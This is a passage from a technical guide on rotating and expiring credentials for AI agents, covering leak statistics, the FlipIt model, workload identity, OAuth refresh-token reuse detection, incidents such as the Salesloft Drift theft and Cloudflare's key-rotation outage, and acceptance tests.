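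Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of keys still visible on the websites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. The number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865, and 660 still worked after nearly six months. Many owners had deleted the key from the page but left it valid, so anyone with an old copy of the page could still use it. Automatic rotation prevents this mistake because it disables the old value whether or not anyone knows about the leak.

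GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The company's 2025 report put the share at 70%, according to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*. If the two reports tested comparable sets, owners disabled only about one in twelve of the remaining secrets in a year. A key that still works after the first weeks following a leak seems likely to keep working for years, and a fixed rotation schedule is most useful for these keys.

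Organizations can be slow to respond to a leak even after a warning, as happened at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises other organizations on protecting their systems. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported in May 2026 that a contractor had kept a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA" containing passwords for dozens of internal systems and administrator keys for three accounts on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government customers. The contractor created the repository on 13 November 2025 and switched off the GitHub feature that blocks people from publishing secrets. One researcher suspected the contractor was using it to copy files between work and home computers.

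GitGuardian's scanners found the repository and sent nine automatic alerts, which went unanswered. One of the company's researchers then contacted KrebsOnSecurity, which alerted CISA on 15 May. The repository soon went offline, but the AWS keys worked for another 48 hours. More than a week after alerting CISA, KrebsOnSecurity reported that the agency was still replacing other secrets. On 20 May, one private key could still open every code repository in the agency's GitHub organization, including private ones.

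The exposure lasted six months, although Truffle Security, another company that scans for leaked keys, found that some of the most sensitive secrets appeared only in late April. Daily rotation would have disabled each leaked key within a day, but it might not have ended the leak. The contractor was regularly adding files to the repository, so replacement keys could easily have ended up there too.

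CISA's experience suggests that routine rotation can also help an organization replace leaked keys faster. In a review published in July, the agency said that changing its keys took longer than expected because its systems and their connections to partners were complex, and it advised others to keep their key management "mature and well-tested". An organization that changes a key at every session finds out early which programs depend on it, so it is less likely to spend two days working this out after a leak.

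CISA also said its logs showed that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environments. But Philippe Caturegli, who runs the security firm Seralys, told KrebsOnSecurity in May that he had tested the AWS keys and found that they could log in to all three accounts. CISA may have left this harmless test out of its statement. Even so, administrator keys that were public for weeks apparently caused no known damage. Thieves do not always use leaked keys within minutes, so an estimate that assumes they do will overstate the harm.

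### When the attacker keeps coming back

The calculations so far concern a single theft, but a determined attacker may steal the new credential after each change. The defender then wants to know what share of the time the attacker will have access. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this contest as a game between a defender and an attacker competing to control one resource, such as a password or key.

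Either player can take control at any time, the defender by changing the key and the attacker by stealing the current one. Each of these moves has a cost, and neither player can see who is in control without making one. A player's score is the share of time it is in control minus the average cost of its moves.

In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Let α₀ be the number of times the defender moves per day and α₁ the number of times the attacker does. Suppose the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. The time between two of the defender's moves is 1/α₀, and the chance that the attacker moves during it is α₁/α₀. If this happens, the attacker's move is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, and on average leaves the attacker in control for half of it. The attacker therefore has control for a share

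α₁ / (2α₀)

of the time. This agrees with the exposure-window formula, since each theft gives the attacker T/2 on average and there are α₁ thefts a day. If the team changes its key every hour and the attacker steals it once a day, the attacker has access for 1/48 of the time, or about 2%. When the attacker moves more often than the defender, the share becomes 1 − α₀/(2α₁). With the two rates swapped, the attacker would have access for about 98% of the time.

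Frequent key changes can also make the attack not worth the effort. On average, a theft gives the attacker control for at most half the interval between changes, which is 1/(2α₀) days if the defender changes the key α₀ times a day. If each theft takes as much effort as k₁ days of control are worth, the attacker loses by attacking at all when 1/(2α₀) is less than k₁, which means that α₀ is greater than 1/(2k₁). For example, if stealing a fresh copy of the key takes as much effort as two hours of access are worth, changing the key more often than every four hours should deter the attacker.

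This works only if changing credentials is easy for the defender. Suppose the defender gives up the equivalent of one minute of control for each change, while the attacker gives up the equivalent of two hours for each theft. At the game's equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing how often they move, the defender moves every four hours and the attacker every 20 days. The attacker has access for about 0.4% of the time, and that access is worth no more than the attacker gave up to get it. The attacker would have the advantage if the defender gave up more per change than the attacker did per theft. Software that changes credentials in seconds therefore puts the defender in a much better position than a person changing passwords by hand, provided the software rarely locks the agent out.

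The model has limits that matter for AI agents. Van Dijk and colleagues designed it for attackers who want lasting control and excluded those with a single mission. An attacker who needs only one request to copy a database is barely hindered by holding the key just 2% of the time. The model also assumes that every defensive move restores full control, which is untrue if the attacker has used the key to create another account. Finally, some thefts are harder to repeat than others. A stranger who found a key in a public repository may have no way to steal the next one, whereas an attacker who can read the agent's logs can copy each new key with almost no effort.

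Timing causes a further problem. If the defender moves at fixed intervals and the attacker learns when the last move happened, the attacker can steal the key straight after each change and have control nearly all the time. This knowledge is easy to get. As the authors of the game point out, anyone who has stolen a password can detect a reset by trying to log in. An agent that changes its key at the start of a scheduled session makes it easier still, because the attacker may know the schedule. (A service with reuse detection, which treats the return of a replaced token as a sign of theft, makes such attempts riskier.)

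One defense is to change credentials at random intervals, chosen so that the time since the last change reveals nothing about when the next will come. The attacker then gains nothing by knowing when the last change happened. But randomness also lengthens the exposure window. Under this schedule, called exponential, the formula E[X²]/(2E[X]) gives a window equal to the whole average gap between changes rather than half of it. If random changes come once an hour on average, a stolen key works for an hour on average, compared with 30 minutes when changes are exactly an hour apart. In the *FlipIt* paper's experiments, the defender did better by waiting a fixed time after each change and then a random time. With a fixed wait of 30 minutes and a random wait that averages 30 minutes, the window is 37.5 minutes.

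Random intervals do not help if the attacker finds out about each change immediately, which is the case Zheng and colleagues studied. Their attacker starts trying to steal the new credential as soon as it appears, so the defender is safe only until that theft succeeds. The best interval between changes then depends on how long thefts take, which defenders rarely know. Zheng and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns the best interval from past compromises, trying long intervals first because these reveal more about the attacker's speed. It suits a service like Facebook, which can pool data from thousands of attacks on different users. The operator of a single agent would have to suffer many thefts before the algorithm became useful.

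## Choosing which agent credential to change, and when

The estimates so far assume that the team can change a credential at any time. In practice, whether it can depends on what the credential does during a session, which differs between passwords and API keys.

### Why a login is the wrong trigger

Fluid Passwords could replace a password seconds after a login because the session cookie was already keeping the user logged in. The user notices nothing unless the site ends open sessions when a password changes. The bug-fixing agent could also change its password for its old issue tracker right after logging in, provided software can complete the tracker's password form.

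An API key serves as both a password and a session cookie, so if the team deletes it during a session, the agent's next request fails. The key therefore has to stay valid while the agent works, which is also when a script is most likely to print it into a log or the model's context.

Many agents also have no login or logout that could trigger a change. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, points out that agents run continuously for days or weeks. If an agent watches a queue of support messages and never stops, a rule to change its key at every session would never change it.

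Changing keys is also difficult when sessions share them. If the team runs five copies of its agent in parallel with one cloud key, changing the key whenever one copy finishes would cut off the other four. If their sessions always overlap, there may never be a time when the key is not in use. The team can give each session its own credential, or let the old and new keys both work for a while, which creates other timing problems.

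### Three procedures

A team can replace a stored key, obtain a new credential that expires automatically, or use an OAuth refresh token that the service replaces each time it is used.

| Procedure | What triggers the change | When the old value stops working | Longer-lived secret that remains, and its holder | What the service must support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a stored key in place | The end of a session, a maximum age or a sign of theft | When someone deletes it, sometimes after a delay | The new key, held by the harness, and the authority to create keys, held by whoever makes the change | Two valid keys at once, and a way for software to create and delete them |
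| Issue an expiring credential for each session | The start of a session, then a timer if the session is long | At its expiry time, or earlier if the service can revoke it | A signing key held by the cloud platform or another identity provider; the agent's machine can still request new credentials | Trust in an outside identity provider, or temporary credentials of its own |
| Exchange a refresh token that changes on every use | The harness needs a new access token | The refresh token at the exchange, the access token at its expiry | The newest refresh token, held by the harness or the company that hosts it | OAuth, with a new refresh token at each exchange |

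*Replacing a stored key* is possible with almost any service that uses API keys. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains how to retire an API key without interrupting a program that uses it. The team sets up the new credential while the old key still works, checks which one the program is using, removes the old key from every place that supplies it, and then deletes the key. The same order works for replacing one API key with another.

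The check matters because Anthropic's software libraries use an API key they find in the environment before they look for the newer kind of credential. If a copy of the old key remains in a startup script, the agent keeps using that key without an error. The team may then believe it has retired a key that the agent still uses daily, or it may delete the key and stop the agent by accident.

Deleted keys can also keep working for a while. When the security company Aikido deleted Google API keys, they kept working for up to 23 minutes. The delay was about one minute for a newer type of Gemini key and five seconds for the keys of Google service accounts (accounts that belong to programs instead of people). With hourly changes, a 23-minute delay would raise the average exposure window from 30 minutes to 53.

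*Issuing an expiring credential* often relies on workload identity. A workload is a running program, such as the agent's harness, and its identity is a set of facts that the platform running it can confirm. For example, GitHub can confirm which repository and branch an automated job belongs to. According to OpenAI's instructions for GitHub users, a job with the right permission can request a signed identity token containing these facts from GitHub. The job sends this token to OpenAI, which checks the signature, compares the facts with a rule the team wrote beforehand, and returns a short-lived access token for its API. The team therefore doesn't have to store an OpenAI key in GitHub.

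Anthropic accepts identity tokens from GitHub, the large cloud platforms and others in the same way. Its access tokens can last from one minute to 24 hours. The default is one hour, though Anthropic suggests 10 minutes on its setup page. Anthropic's library starts requesting the next token two minutes before the current one expires and reports an error if it still has no new token with 30 seconds left. OpenAI's access tokens last at most an hour and never longer than the identity token behind them, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*. OpenAI issues no refresh token with them, so the program repeats the exchange when it needs another access token.

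Cloud companies also issue temporary credentials for their own services. On AWS, a program can take on a role (a named set of permissions) and receive credentials that last one hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the administrator allows it. The bug-fixing agent could run its tests with these credentials instead of keeping a permanent cloud key.

Anthropic's hosted Claude agent can also prove its identity to a customer's cloud account with a signed token, so the customer does not have to store a credential with Anthropic. The token expires after 10 minutes, and Anthropic cannot revoke it sooner.

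These tokens are renewed on a timer, regardless of when the agent's sessions start or end. With 10-minute tokens renewed two minutes early, a three-hour session uses 23 of them, while a two-minute session leaves behind a token that works for another eight minutes. An attacker who controls the agent's machine can also request new tokens, just as the harness does. Workload identity removes the stored key that a stranger might find in a file, but it protects much less against someone already running code in the job.

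*Exchanging a refresh token* suits services where a person first has to approve the agent's access, as with the team's code host. If the host returns a new refresh token with each new access token and disables the old one, a thief who copied the old one can no longer use it. The OAuth standard allows services to do this but does not require it. If a service keeps the same refresh token for months, a thief can use a stolen copy for that long, even if the access tokens are short-lived.

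A refresh token of this kind changes only when the harness uses it. If the agent is idle for a month, the token stays the same all month, so a team would also need to set a maximum age. If the harness loses the newest token, a person has to log in and approve the connection again.

### Tokens that outlive their parent

The second and third procedures use one credential to obtain another. When the team changes the first credential and deletes the old key, a short-lived token obtained with that key may still work until it expires, because many services check only the token's signature and expiry date. This check is fast because the server does not have to consult a central database.

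Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for deleting a service account's key, warns that deletion does not revoke short-lived credentials already issued from that key. A thief who used a stolen key just before an hourly change to obtain credentials lasting 12 hours would therefore keep access for almost 12 hours after the team thought it had locked everyone out.

AWS cannot revoke temporary credentials before they expire either, but it checks their permissions at every request, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. An administrator can therefore add a rule that refuses requests made with temporary credentials issued before a chosen time. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* notes that legitimate users then have to obtain new credentials too. The rule does not affect permanent keys, so the team must also replace any that the thief may have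 copied. AWS's instructions for cleaning up a compromised account tell administrators to keep the rule in place for 36 hours, since removing it earlier could let an unexpired session work again.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ on whether turning off the rule under which a program obtains its tokens also cancels the tokens already issued. According to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*, archiving the rule stops new tokens immediately, but existing ones work until they expire, which could take up to 24 hours if the team has chosen the longest lifetime. For its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI revokes the tokens issued under a rule when an administrator disables that rule. An ordinary edit, such as reducing the agent's permissions, affects only new tokens, according to OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*, so an administrator who discovers a theft should disable the rule instead of editing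 it.

A team can test this before relying on either company by obtaining a token, deleting or disabling whatever produced it, and trying the token every minute until it fails. The time from the deletion or disabling to the failure is the shortest exposure window the team can achieve in an emergency, however often it normally changes credentials.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from the customers of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Salesloft, which owned Drift, connected it to other services its customers used, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Drift therefore held tokens for a large number of companies in one place. SC Media reports that more than 700 organizations were affected.

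According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens. Salesloft did not say when the tokens were taken. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used them against Salesforce customers from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, at least 12 days after the attacker first used one.

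This did not cover everything the attacker had taken. Larsen and colleagues found on 28 August that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens. Salesloft later changed the client keys that identified Drift to other services. In this case, changing the parent credentials invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once. But customers who had connected Drift to a service with an API key had to revoke the key themselves at that service.

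The internet company Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account late on 12 August and explored the account's contents during the next two days. After nearly 48 hours without activity, the attacker returned on 16 August to count the support cases, and on 17 August copied their text in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the credentials on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August.

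Kolhe, who runs the AI agent business at the identity software company Okta, argues that the real weakness was the tokens' long life, since many were months old and still worked. The Cloudflare timeline partly supports this. If the attacker had stolen only a one-hour access token, it would have expired long before the attacker returned on 16 August. Even the weekly change that Cloudflare later adopted for its connected services would have had about a 65% chance of falling in the four and a half days between the attacker's first login and copying data.

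Shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference if the attacker also had the refresh tokens. A refresh token that changed on every use would have helped more, since the attacker's copy would have stopped working once Drift used its own. But the attacker had broken into the environment where Drift kept the tokens, and could have taken each replacement while that access lasted. Investigators date the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September.

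Drift could also have obtained a separate credential for each chat with a website visitor. A thief would then have found only the tokens of the chats in progress. But visitors arrive at all hours, including when no administrator is there to approve access, so part of Drift would have needed standing authority to obtain tokens. If that authority had been in the same AWS environment, the attacker could have used it. Expiry at every session would have helped little unless Salesloft kept this authority somewhere the attacker had not reached.

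Expiry would not have prevented the copying itself either. The export took just over three minutes, so a 10-minute token would have lasted long enough, although the attacker would not have had days to prepare. Limits on what Drift could read would have protected more of the data, because a chat agent seldom needs the text of every support case. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in that text, where customers or staff had pasted them, and replaced them all. It found no suspicious use of those tokens, but changing Drift's tokens would not have disabled any of them.

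### How long a credential should last

When choosing a credential's lifetime, a team should first consider the most harmful request the credential allows. If one request can delete a production database or export every customer record, even a one-minute token is too risky, and the team should remove that permission or require a person's approval. The same applies to a credential that can create other credentials, since those may still work after the original expires.

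When harm grows over time, the team can set an upper limit on a credential's lifetime by dividing the largest loss it would accept by the loss per minute. If a stolen token for an AI model could run up $5 of charges a minute and the team is willing to lose $50, the token should last no more than 10 minutes. OpenAI also recommends 10 minutes as a starting point for Codex, but its reason is to limit how long a token can keep working after the rules change.

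Renewal failures limit how short a token's lifetime can be. Anthropic's library has 90 seconds from its first attempt to renew a token before it reports an error. If the service that issues tokens goes down for five minutes at a random moment, a busy agent with 10-minute tokens has a 44% chance of failing to renew in time. With one-hour tokens the chance is 6%, because the agent renews them less often.

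Renewing earlier makes the agent more reliable, but gives a thief more time. A harness that renews a one-hour token after 30 minutes can keep working through an outage of almost half an hour. The token in use has 30 to 60 minutes left, so a copy stolen at a random moment works for 45 minutes on average. For a 10-minute token renewed two minutes before it expires, the average is six minutes.

Task length has little effect on how long a credential must last if the harness can renew it during the task. An agent that runs for three weeks can use 10-minute tokens throughout. A credential that the harness cannot renew has to last as long as the longest task the team expects, plus some time for delays, or the agent may stop with its work half done. A three-hour test run, for example, might need a four-hour credential. If the service allows it, the harness should revoke the credential when the run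 ends, so that the extra hour is available only when the tests run late.

The upper and lower limits on token lifetime may conflict. If the acceptable loss allows only 10 minutes but outages at the issuing service often last 15, the team can lower the account's spending limit. Halving the possible loss per minute doubles the acceptable lifetime to 20 minutes. A 20-minute token renewed after four minutes would keep the agent running through nearly all of those outages.

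A stored API key usually has no expiry date, so the team has to enforce these limits by replacing the key on a schedule. It can replace the key between sessions and set a maximum age for periods when the agent is idle or runs continuously. If the shortest practical schedule still leaves a larger possible loss than the team can accept, the team should move the agent to a service that issues expiring credentials or give the key fewer permissions.

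## Replacing a credential without lockouts or undetected copies

A mistake in changing a key can lock the agent out or leave a thief's copy working without anyone noticing. Frequent changes make even rare mistakes matter. An agent that changes its key every hour does so 8,760 times a year, so a procedure that works 99.9% of the time would fail about nine times a year.

### The order for a stored key

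Replacing a key safely means keeping the old one working until the agent has definitely moved to the new one. The harness, or a separate program acting for it, creates a second key, saves it, tests it with a harmless request and switches every program to it. It then revokes the old key and confirms that the service refuses it. AWS recommends much the same order for its access keys, but tells users to deactivate the old key before deleting it, so that an administrator can reactivate it if something breaks.

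On 21 March 2025, Cloudflare caused a 67-minute outage by deleting an old key without checking that production had switched to the new one. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) explains that engineers were replacing the key that R2, Cloudflare's file storage service, uses to reach its own storage systems. Their command to install the new key left out the name of the production system, so the key went to a development copy instead. They deleted the old key eighteen minutes later. During the outage, every attempt to store a file failed, as did about 35% of attempts to read one.

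The deletion took time to spread through Cloudflare's systems, and the errors began 61 minutes later. An hour without errors after a deletion therefore doesn't show that the key was unused. The engineers at first suspected that the new key was spreading slowly, so they created another and installed it in the same wrong place. Cloudflare now logs the last characters of the production key's ID, and staff must match them to the new key before deleting the old one.

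An agent's operator needs to check that the harness has the new key. A test from a developer's laptop shows only that the key is valid. A running program also keeps the environment variables it started with, so a harness may use the old key for days after someone updates the file that sets them. TechTarget's *Rotate AWS access keys to boost cloud security* points out that AWS can report when a key was last used. If the old key is used after the switch, either a program still depends on it or someone else has a copy.

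### What a crash leaves behind

The table shows what remains if the program that changes an API key crashes after each step.

| Last step completed | What the crash leaves behind | What to do on restart |
|---|---|---|
| Create the new key | Two working keys, one of which nobody has saved | Delete the unsaved key and create another |
| Save it | Two saved, working keys, with the agent on the old one | Test the new key |
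| Test it | The same | Switch the agent to the new key |
| Switch every program | The agent on the new key, and an old key that still works for a thief | Check that every program has switched, then revoke the old key |
| Revoke the old key | The agent on the new key, and an old key that may work for some minutes | Try the old key until the service refuses it |
| Confirm the refusal | One working key | Record the change as finished |

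If the harness crashes after creating a key but before saving it, the key's value may be lost, because the service chooses the value and often shows it only once. AWS allows each user at most two access keys, so an unsaved key can fill the second slot and block the next replacement until someone deletes it. The harness can identify the unsaved key by comparing the service's list of key IDs with the IDs it has saved.

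None of these crashes locks the agent out, but every crash before the revocation leaves a stolen copy working. The team therefore needs an alert when a change doesn't finish on time. AWS's *Lambda rotation functions* describes how a crash can also block later changes in AWS Secrets Manager, a service that stores and rotates credentials. Secrets Manager labels a new value as pending until the change is complete. If a crash leaves that label in place, any later attempt returns an error, because the service treats the earlier change as still in progress. Meanwhile, the agent keeps working normally with its old key.

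Passwords need a slightly different order, because the harness chooses the new password itself and can save it before sending it to the site. Secrets Manager does this, then changes the password at the service, tests it and labels it as current. After a crash, the next run finds the pending password and can try it. If the site rejects it, the change never went through and the old password should still work. This order avoids both lockouts that Fluid Passwords risked, one from a rejected password and the other from a crash before saving.

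Code that changes credentials handles them in readable form, and AWS warns developers to keep sensitive information out of the code's logs.

### What an overlap costs

After the team switches to a new key, the old one also works until the team revokes it. If the team switches keys every T hours and revokes the old one V hours after each switch, a key stolen at a random moment while in use works for T/2 + V hours on average. With hourly switches and a 10-minute overlap, that average is 40 minutes, compared with 30 minutes without the overlap.

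Agents that run in parallel can make the overlap much longer. Suppose five copies of the bug-fixing agent share a cloud key, each session lasts up to three hours, and the harness reads the key only when a session starts. The old key then has to work for three hours after each switch, because a session may have started just before it. Changing the key every hour would give an average exposure window of 3.5 hours, with four keys working at any time.

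AWS would not allow that many keys because it limits each user to two. The team would have to delete one before creating the next, so it could change the key at most once every three hours, and the average window would be 4.5 hours. A harness that rereads the key before each request needs an overlap of only a few seconds.

### How an old token can reveal a theft

Replacing a password or API key normally gives no sign that someone has stolen it. If a thief tries a password that Fluid Passwords has already replaced, the login fails just as it would after a typing mistake. API keys have much the same problem at services that don't record which old key someone tried. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, found that Google's usage graph puts requests made with any deleted key into one "unknown" group, so an investigator can't tell whether a request came from a thief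 with last week's leaked key or from a forgotten program with a different one.

Reuse detection solves this by keeping a record of replaced tokens and treating reuse of one as a sign that two parties hold copies. Teodori (2026), in *NEBULA*, a specification for refresh tokens, traces the idea to a 2006 design by Jaspan for the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Each cookie contains two random numbers. The first identifies the series of cookies that began with a particular login and stays the same throughout, while the second changes each time the site uses the cookie to log the user in. If a cookie arrives with a valid series number and an outdated second number, someone must have used a copy. The site then warns the user and ends all of the user's remembered logins.

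The series number prevents false alarms. If the site treated every invalid cookie as evidence of theft, anyone could log a user out by sending a made-up cookie with their username.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standard, included reuse detection in its 2025 security guidance, RFC 9700. The guidance covers refresh tokens issued to public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret, such as an agent on a user's laptop. The service must either tie each refresh token to a private key or replace it at every use and record which token replaced which. If someone presents a replaced token, the service revokes the active one. This requirement doesn't apply to a program that has its own client secret, as programs on a company's server often do, so the team should check whether its code host replaces refresh tokens for a hosted agent.

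NEBULA specifies many details that RFC 9700 leaves to each service. A NEBULA token contains a public part, which the service uses to look up the token's record, and a secret part, which proves the caller holds the token. The record contains the token's status, which is active, rotated (already replaced) or revoked, and its family, meaning all the refresh tokens that descend from one login. When someone presents a rotated token, the service revokes the whole family. It checks the secret part first, so someone who has seen only the public part in a log can't cut off the agent.

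Teodori published code for NEBULA in ten programming languages and 38 test scenarios that all ten versions run. No live service had used it by August 2026, and nobody had independently audited it or formally proved its security, so it is more useful as a checklist of details to get right than as a proven product.

### Whether the owner or the thief refreshes first

Suppose the bug-fixing agent logs in to its code host at minute 0 and receives a refresh token, R1, and an access token that lasts an hour. At minute 10, an outsider copies R1 from a log.

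If the thief waits until minute 75 to try R1, the host refuses it, since the harness exchanged it for a new refresh token, R2, at minute 60. The host also revokes R2, because it can't tell which caller is the thief. The team learns that R1 leaked, but the agent loses access until a person approves the connection again. Someone who finds an old token therefore can't use the account but can still interrupt the agent's work.

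If the thief exchanges R1 at minute 12, they receive R2 and an hour-long access token. The harness still has R1 and a working access token from its login, so nothing seems wrong until it presents R1 at minute 60. The host then detects that R1 was already replaced, 48 minutes after the thief used it, and revokes the thief's R2.

The thief may keep access after that, because the access token issued at minute 12 may still work until minute 72 despite the revocation. If the thief refreshed again at minute 59, the new access token would work until minute 119. In general, if access tokens last L minutes and the harness refreshes whenever one expires, the thief's access ends less than 2L minutes after the theft. With 10-minute access tokens, the thief therefore has access for less than 20 minutes.

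This limit depends on the harness using its refresh token again. If the agent finishes at minute 40 and never uses R1 again, the thief can keep refreshing, and the server never receives the replaced token that would reveal the copy. RFC 9700 recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but Teodori points out that each refresh by the thief restarts that period. Only a deadline fixed at login and never extended ends the thief's access. If the code host sets that deadline at 30 days, the thief could have access for most of a month after a 40-minute session.

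An agent with short sessions leaves many abandoned logins, so its harness should revoke the refresh token at the end of each session. Under NEBULA, this works even if a thief has already exchanged the harness's token, R1, for a new one, R2. The service still accepts R1 for logout and then revokes the whole token family, including R2. Other services may reject a logout request that uses a replaced token, so the team should test this.

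### Two refreshes at the same moment

A service can fail to detect reuse if it handles two refreshes at once. Suppose the harness and the thief both send R1 at minute 60. The service reads R1's record for both requests before updating it for either, so it finds R1 active both times. It then issues R2 to one caller and R3 to the other, and marks R1 as rotated.

Each caller now has a valid refresh token and receives its own series of replacements. If each uses only its newest token, the service never receives a replaced token, so it doesn't report an error, and the thief keeps access until the token family finally expires. An automatic retry can cause the same split without a thief. If the harness resends its request because the first reply is slow, the service may issue two tokens. The harness then uses one, and the other remains valid but unmonitored.

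A service can prevent this with a compare-and-set write, which changes R1's status to "rotated" only if it is still "active". The write is atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen between the check and the change. The database also returns the number of records changed. The first request changes one record, so the service issues a token. The second changes none, so the service cancels the token it had prepared and returns a conflict error.

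Several widely used projects have had this flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53517* (2026) describes how Better Auth, a login library for web applications, could split a family this way. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-392p-2q2v-4372*, Better Auth's developers fixed the flaw with a compare-and-set write and a database rule against duplicate tokens. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1035* reports a similar race in the login server Keycloak, and Apache's *CVE-2026-50631* reports one in the web-services framework CXF. In both, simultaneous requests could obtain several access tokens with a single-use refresh token. An unpublished draft of NEBULA also had the flaw.

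Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CGR7Y3J8 · supabase/auth* describes a related case that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found by reading source code. The login server Supabase Auth deleted a single-use login code after checking it, but treated the deletion as successful even if another request had already deleted the code. Two simultaneous requests could therefore each start a session. Supabase released a patch in July 2026. Red Hat and Anthropic rated their respective flaws as low in severity, which is reasonable because an attacker must already hold a valid token or code, but reuse detection is meant to limit the damage in exactly that situation.

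### Parallel agents and false alarms

Compare-and-set protects the service's records, but it doesn't let several agents safely share one refresh token. If two copies of an agent refresh at the same time, one receives a new token and the other receives a conflict error. Under NEBULA, a program should retry once after a conflict. But if the second copy retries with R1, the old token, the service detects that R1 has been replaced and revokes the token family, which locks out both copies. The second copy should therefore reload the saved token before it retries, in case the first has already stored a newer one.

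OpenAI's Codex had this kind of problem when users left several copies running. Chen explains in *Fix*, a note on a change to Codex's code, that one copy could replace the token on disk while another still had the old token in memory and tried to refresh with it. The change makes Codex reread the saved login before refreshing.

OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* covers automated jobs that run Codex with a person's ChatGPT login, though OpenAI recommends an API key for most such jobs. Codex keeps its login tokens in a file and refreshes them when they are about eight days old. OpenAI says only one machine, or one series of jobs that never overlap, should use each copy of the file. A job on a temporary machine must save the updated file before the machine disappears. If the next job restores an older copy, the refresh may fail, and a person then has to log in again.

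A service can't distinguish a restored backup from a theft, because in both cases it receives a token it has already replaced. If the team's agents share tokens or restart from old copies of a machine, the alarm will go off regularly for harmless reasons, and the team may start logging in again without investigating. Giving each agent its own login avoids most of these false alarms and lets the team identify which agent's token leaked.

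### Grace periods and lost replies

Even a single agent can set off a false alarm. Suppose the harness sends R1, the service replaces it with R2, and the reply is lost. The harness still has R1 and sends it again, so the service receives a token it has already replaced. To avoid a lockout, some services accept an old token for a short grace period. Okta offers a setting for this, as hhow09 notes in a blog post about refresh tokens.

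NEBULA allows a grace period but turns it off by default because it can hide a theft. Suppose the period is 30 seconds, and the harness exchanges R1 for R2 at minute 60. Ten seconds later, a thief sends R1. The service treats this as a retry after a lost reply, cancels R2 and gives the thief a new token, R3. Without a grace period, the same request would have set off the alarm immediately, and the thief would have received no token.

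At minute 120 the harness tries R2, and the service returns only an error that the token has been revoked. The team will probably assume something broke and approve the connection again. The new approval starts a new token family, while the thief keeps using the old family.

NEBULA limits the damage in two ways. The grace period always starts when the service first replaces the token, so repeated retries can't extend it. A retry also fails if anyone has already exchanged the replacement. This gives little protection to an agent with hour-long access tokens, because the harness won't normally exchange the replacement for another hour.

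A thief who tries R1 at a random moment in the hour after its replacement has a 0.8% chance of hitting a 30-second grace period, or an 8.3% chance of hitting a five-minute one. But a thief who is reading the agent's logs live may see the refresh and can then send R1 immediately. A short grace period therefore helps mainly against thieves who don't know when the agent refreshes.

Teodori recommends leaving the period at zero unless lost replies are a known problem, and otherwise watching for a rise in "revoked" errors. The harness can also respond to such an error by logging out with the revoked token before anyone reapproves the connection. Under NEBULA, this closes the whole family and cuts off the thief.

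### Keeping records of old tokens

Reuse detection also fails if the service deletes its records of replaced tokens. Developers often set databases to delete old records automatically, and replaced tokens seem safe to delete. Without the record, the service can't distinguish a replaced token from a random string, so it refuses the token but leaves the rest of the family working. If a thief had refreshed first, the harness's next attempt to refresh would fail without ending the thief's access.

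NEBULA requires services to keep each record until the family's final deadline. This takes little storage, because an agent that refreshes every 10 minutes for 30 days creates 4,320 records.

The records also have to survive a restart. Red Hat (2026) describes another flaw in Keycloak. Restarting the server could reset its internal timing and let an attacker use a captured refresh token that the server had already revoked. This is worse than a missed alarm because the server accepts the old token again.

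### Acceptance tests

Most of these failures produce no error during normal use, so the team has to trigger them deliberately. The tests should use a separate login with access to nothing important, since several of them will lock out any program that uses that login.

To test reuse detection, the tester refreshes once and then presents the old refresh token again. The service should refuse it, the newest refresh token should then fail too, and someone on the team should receive an alert. If the newest token still works, the service has no reuse detection or no longer has a record of the old token. The tester should also try the access token issued before the alarm, to see how long it keeps working after the revocation. Repeating the test with a fresh login and waiting several days before the replay shows whether the service keeps its records. A team that runs its own login server should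 also restart it before replaying the token.

To test a stored key, the tester stops the program after each step in the crash table, then restarts it. The agent should still work, and the next scheduled change should succeed without help. The service should end up with one valid key, which the tester can confirm by listing the keys in the account. For a refresh token, the tester should also block the service's reply to see whether an ordinary retry locks the agent out.

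To test concurrent refreshes, the tester sends the same refresh token in two simultaneous requests and repeats this many times, with a fresh login each time. Each pair of requests should return at most one new refresh token. If the service has a grace period, a pair may return two, but at most one should keep working. The tester then exchanges each new token. If both exchanges in a pair succeed, the token family has split into two lines of valid tokens. NEBULA's scenarios force the compare-and-set write to fail and check that the service responds correctly, but they can't show that a team's own database performs the write atomically. Testing that requires real simultaneous requests.

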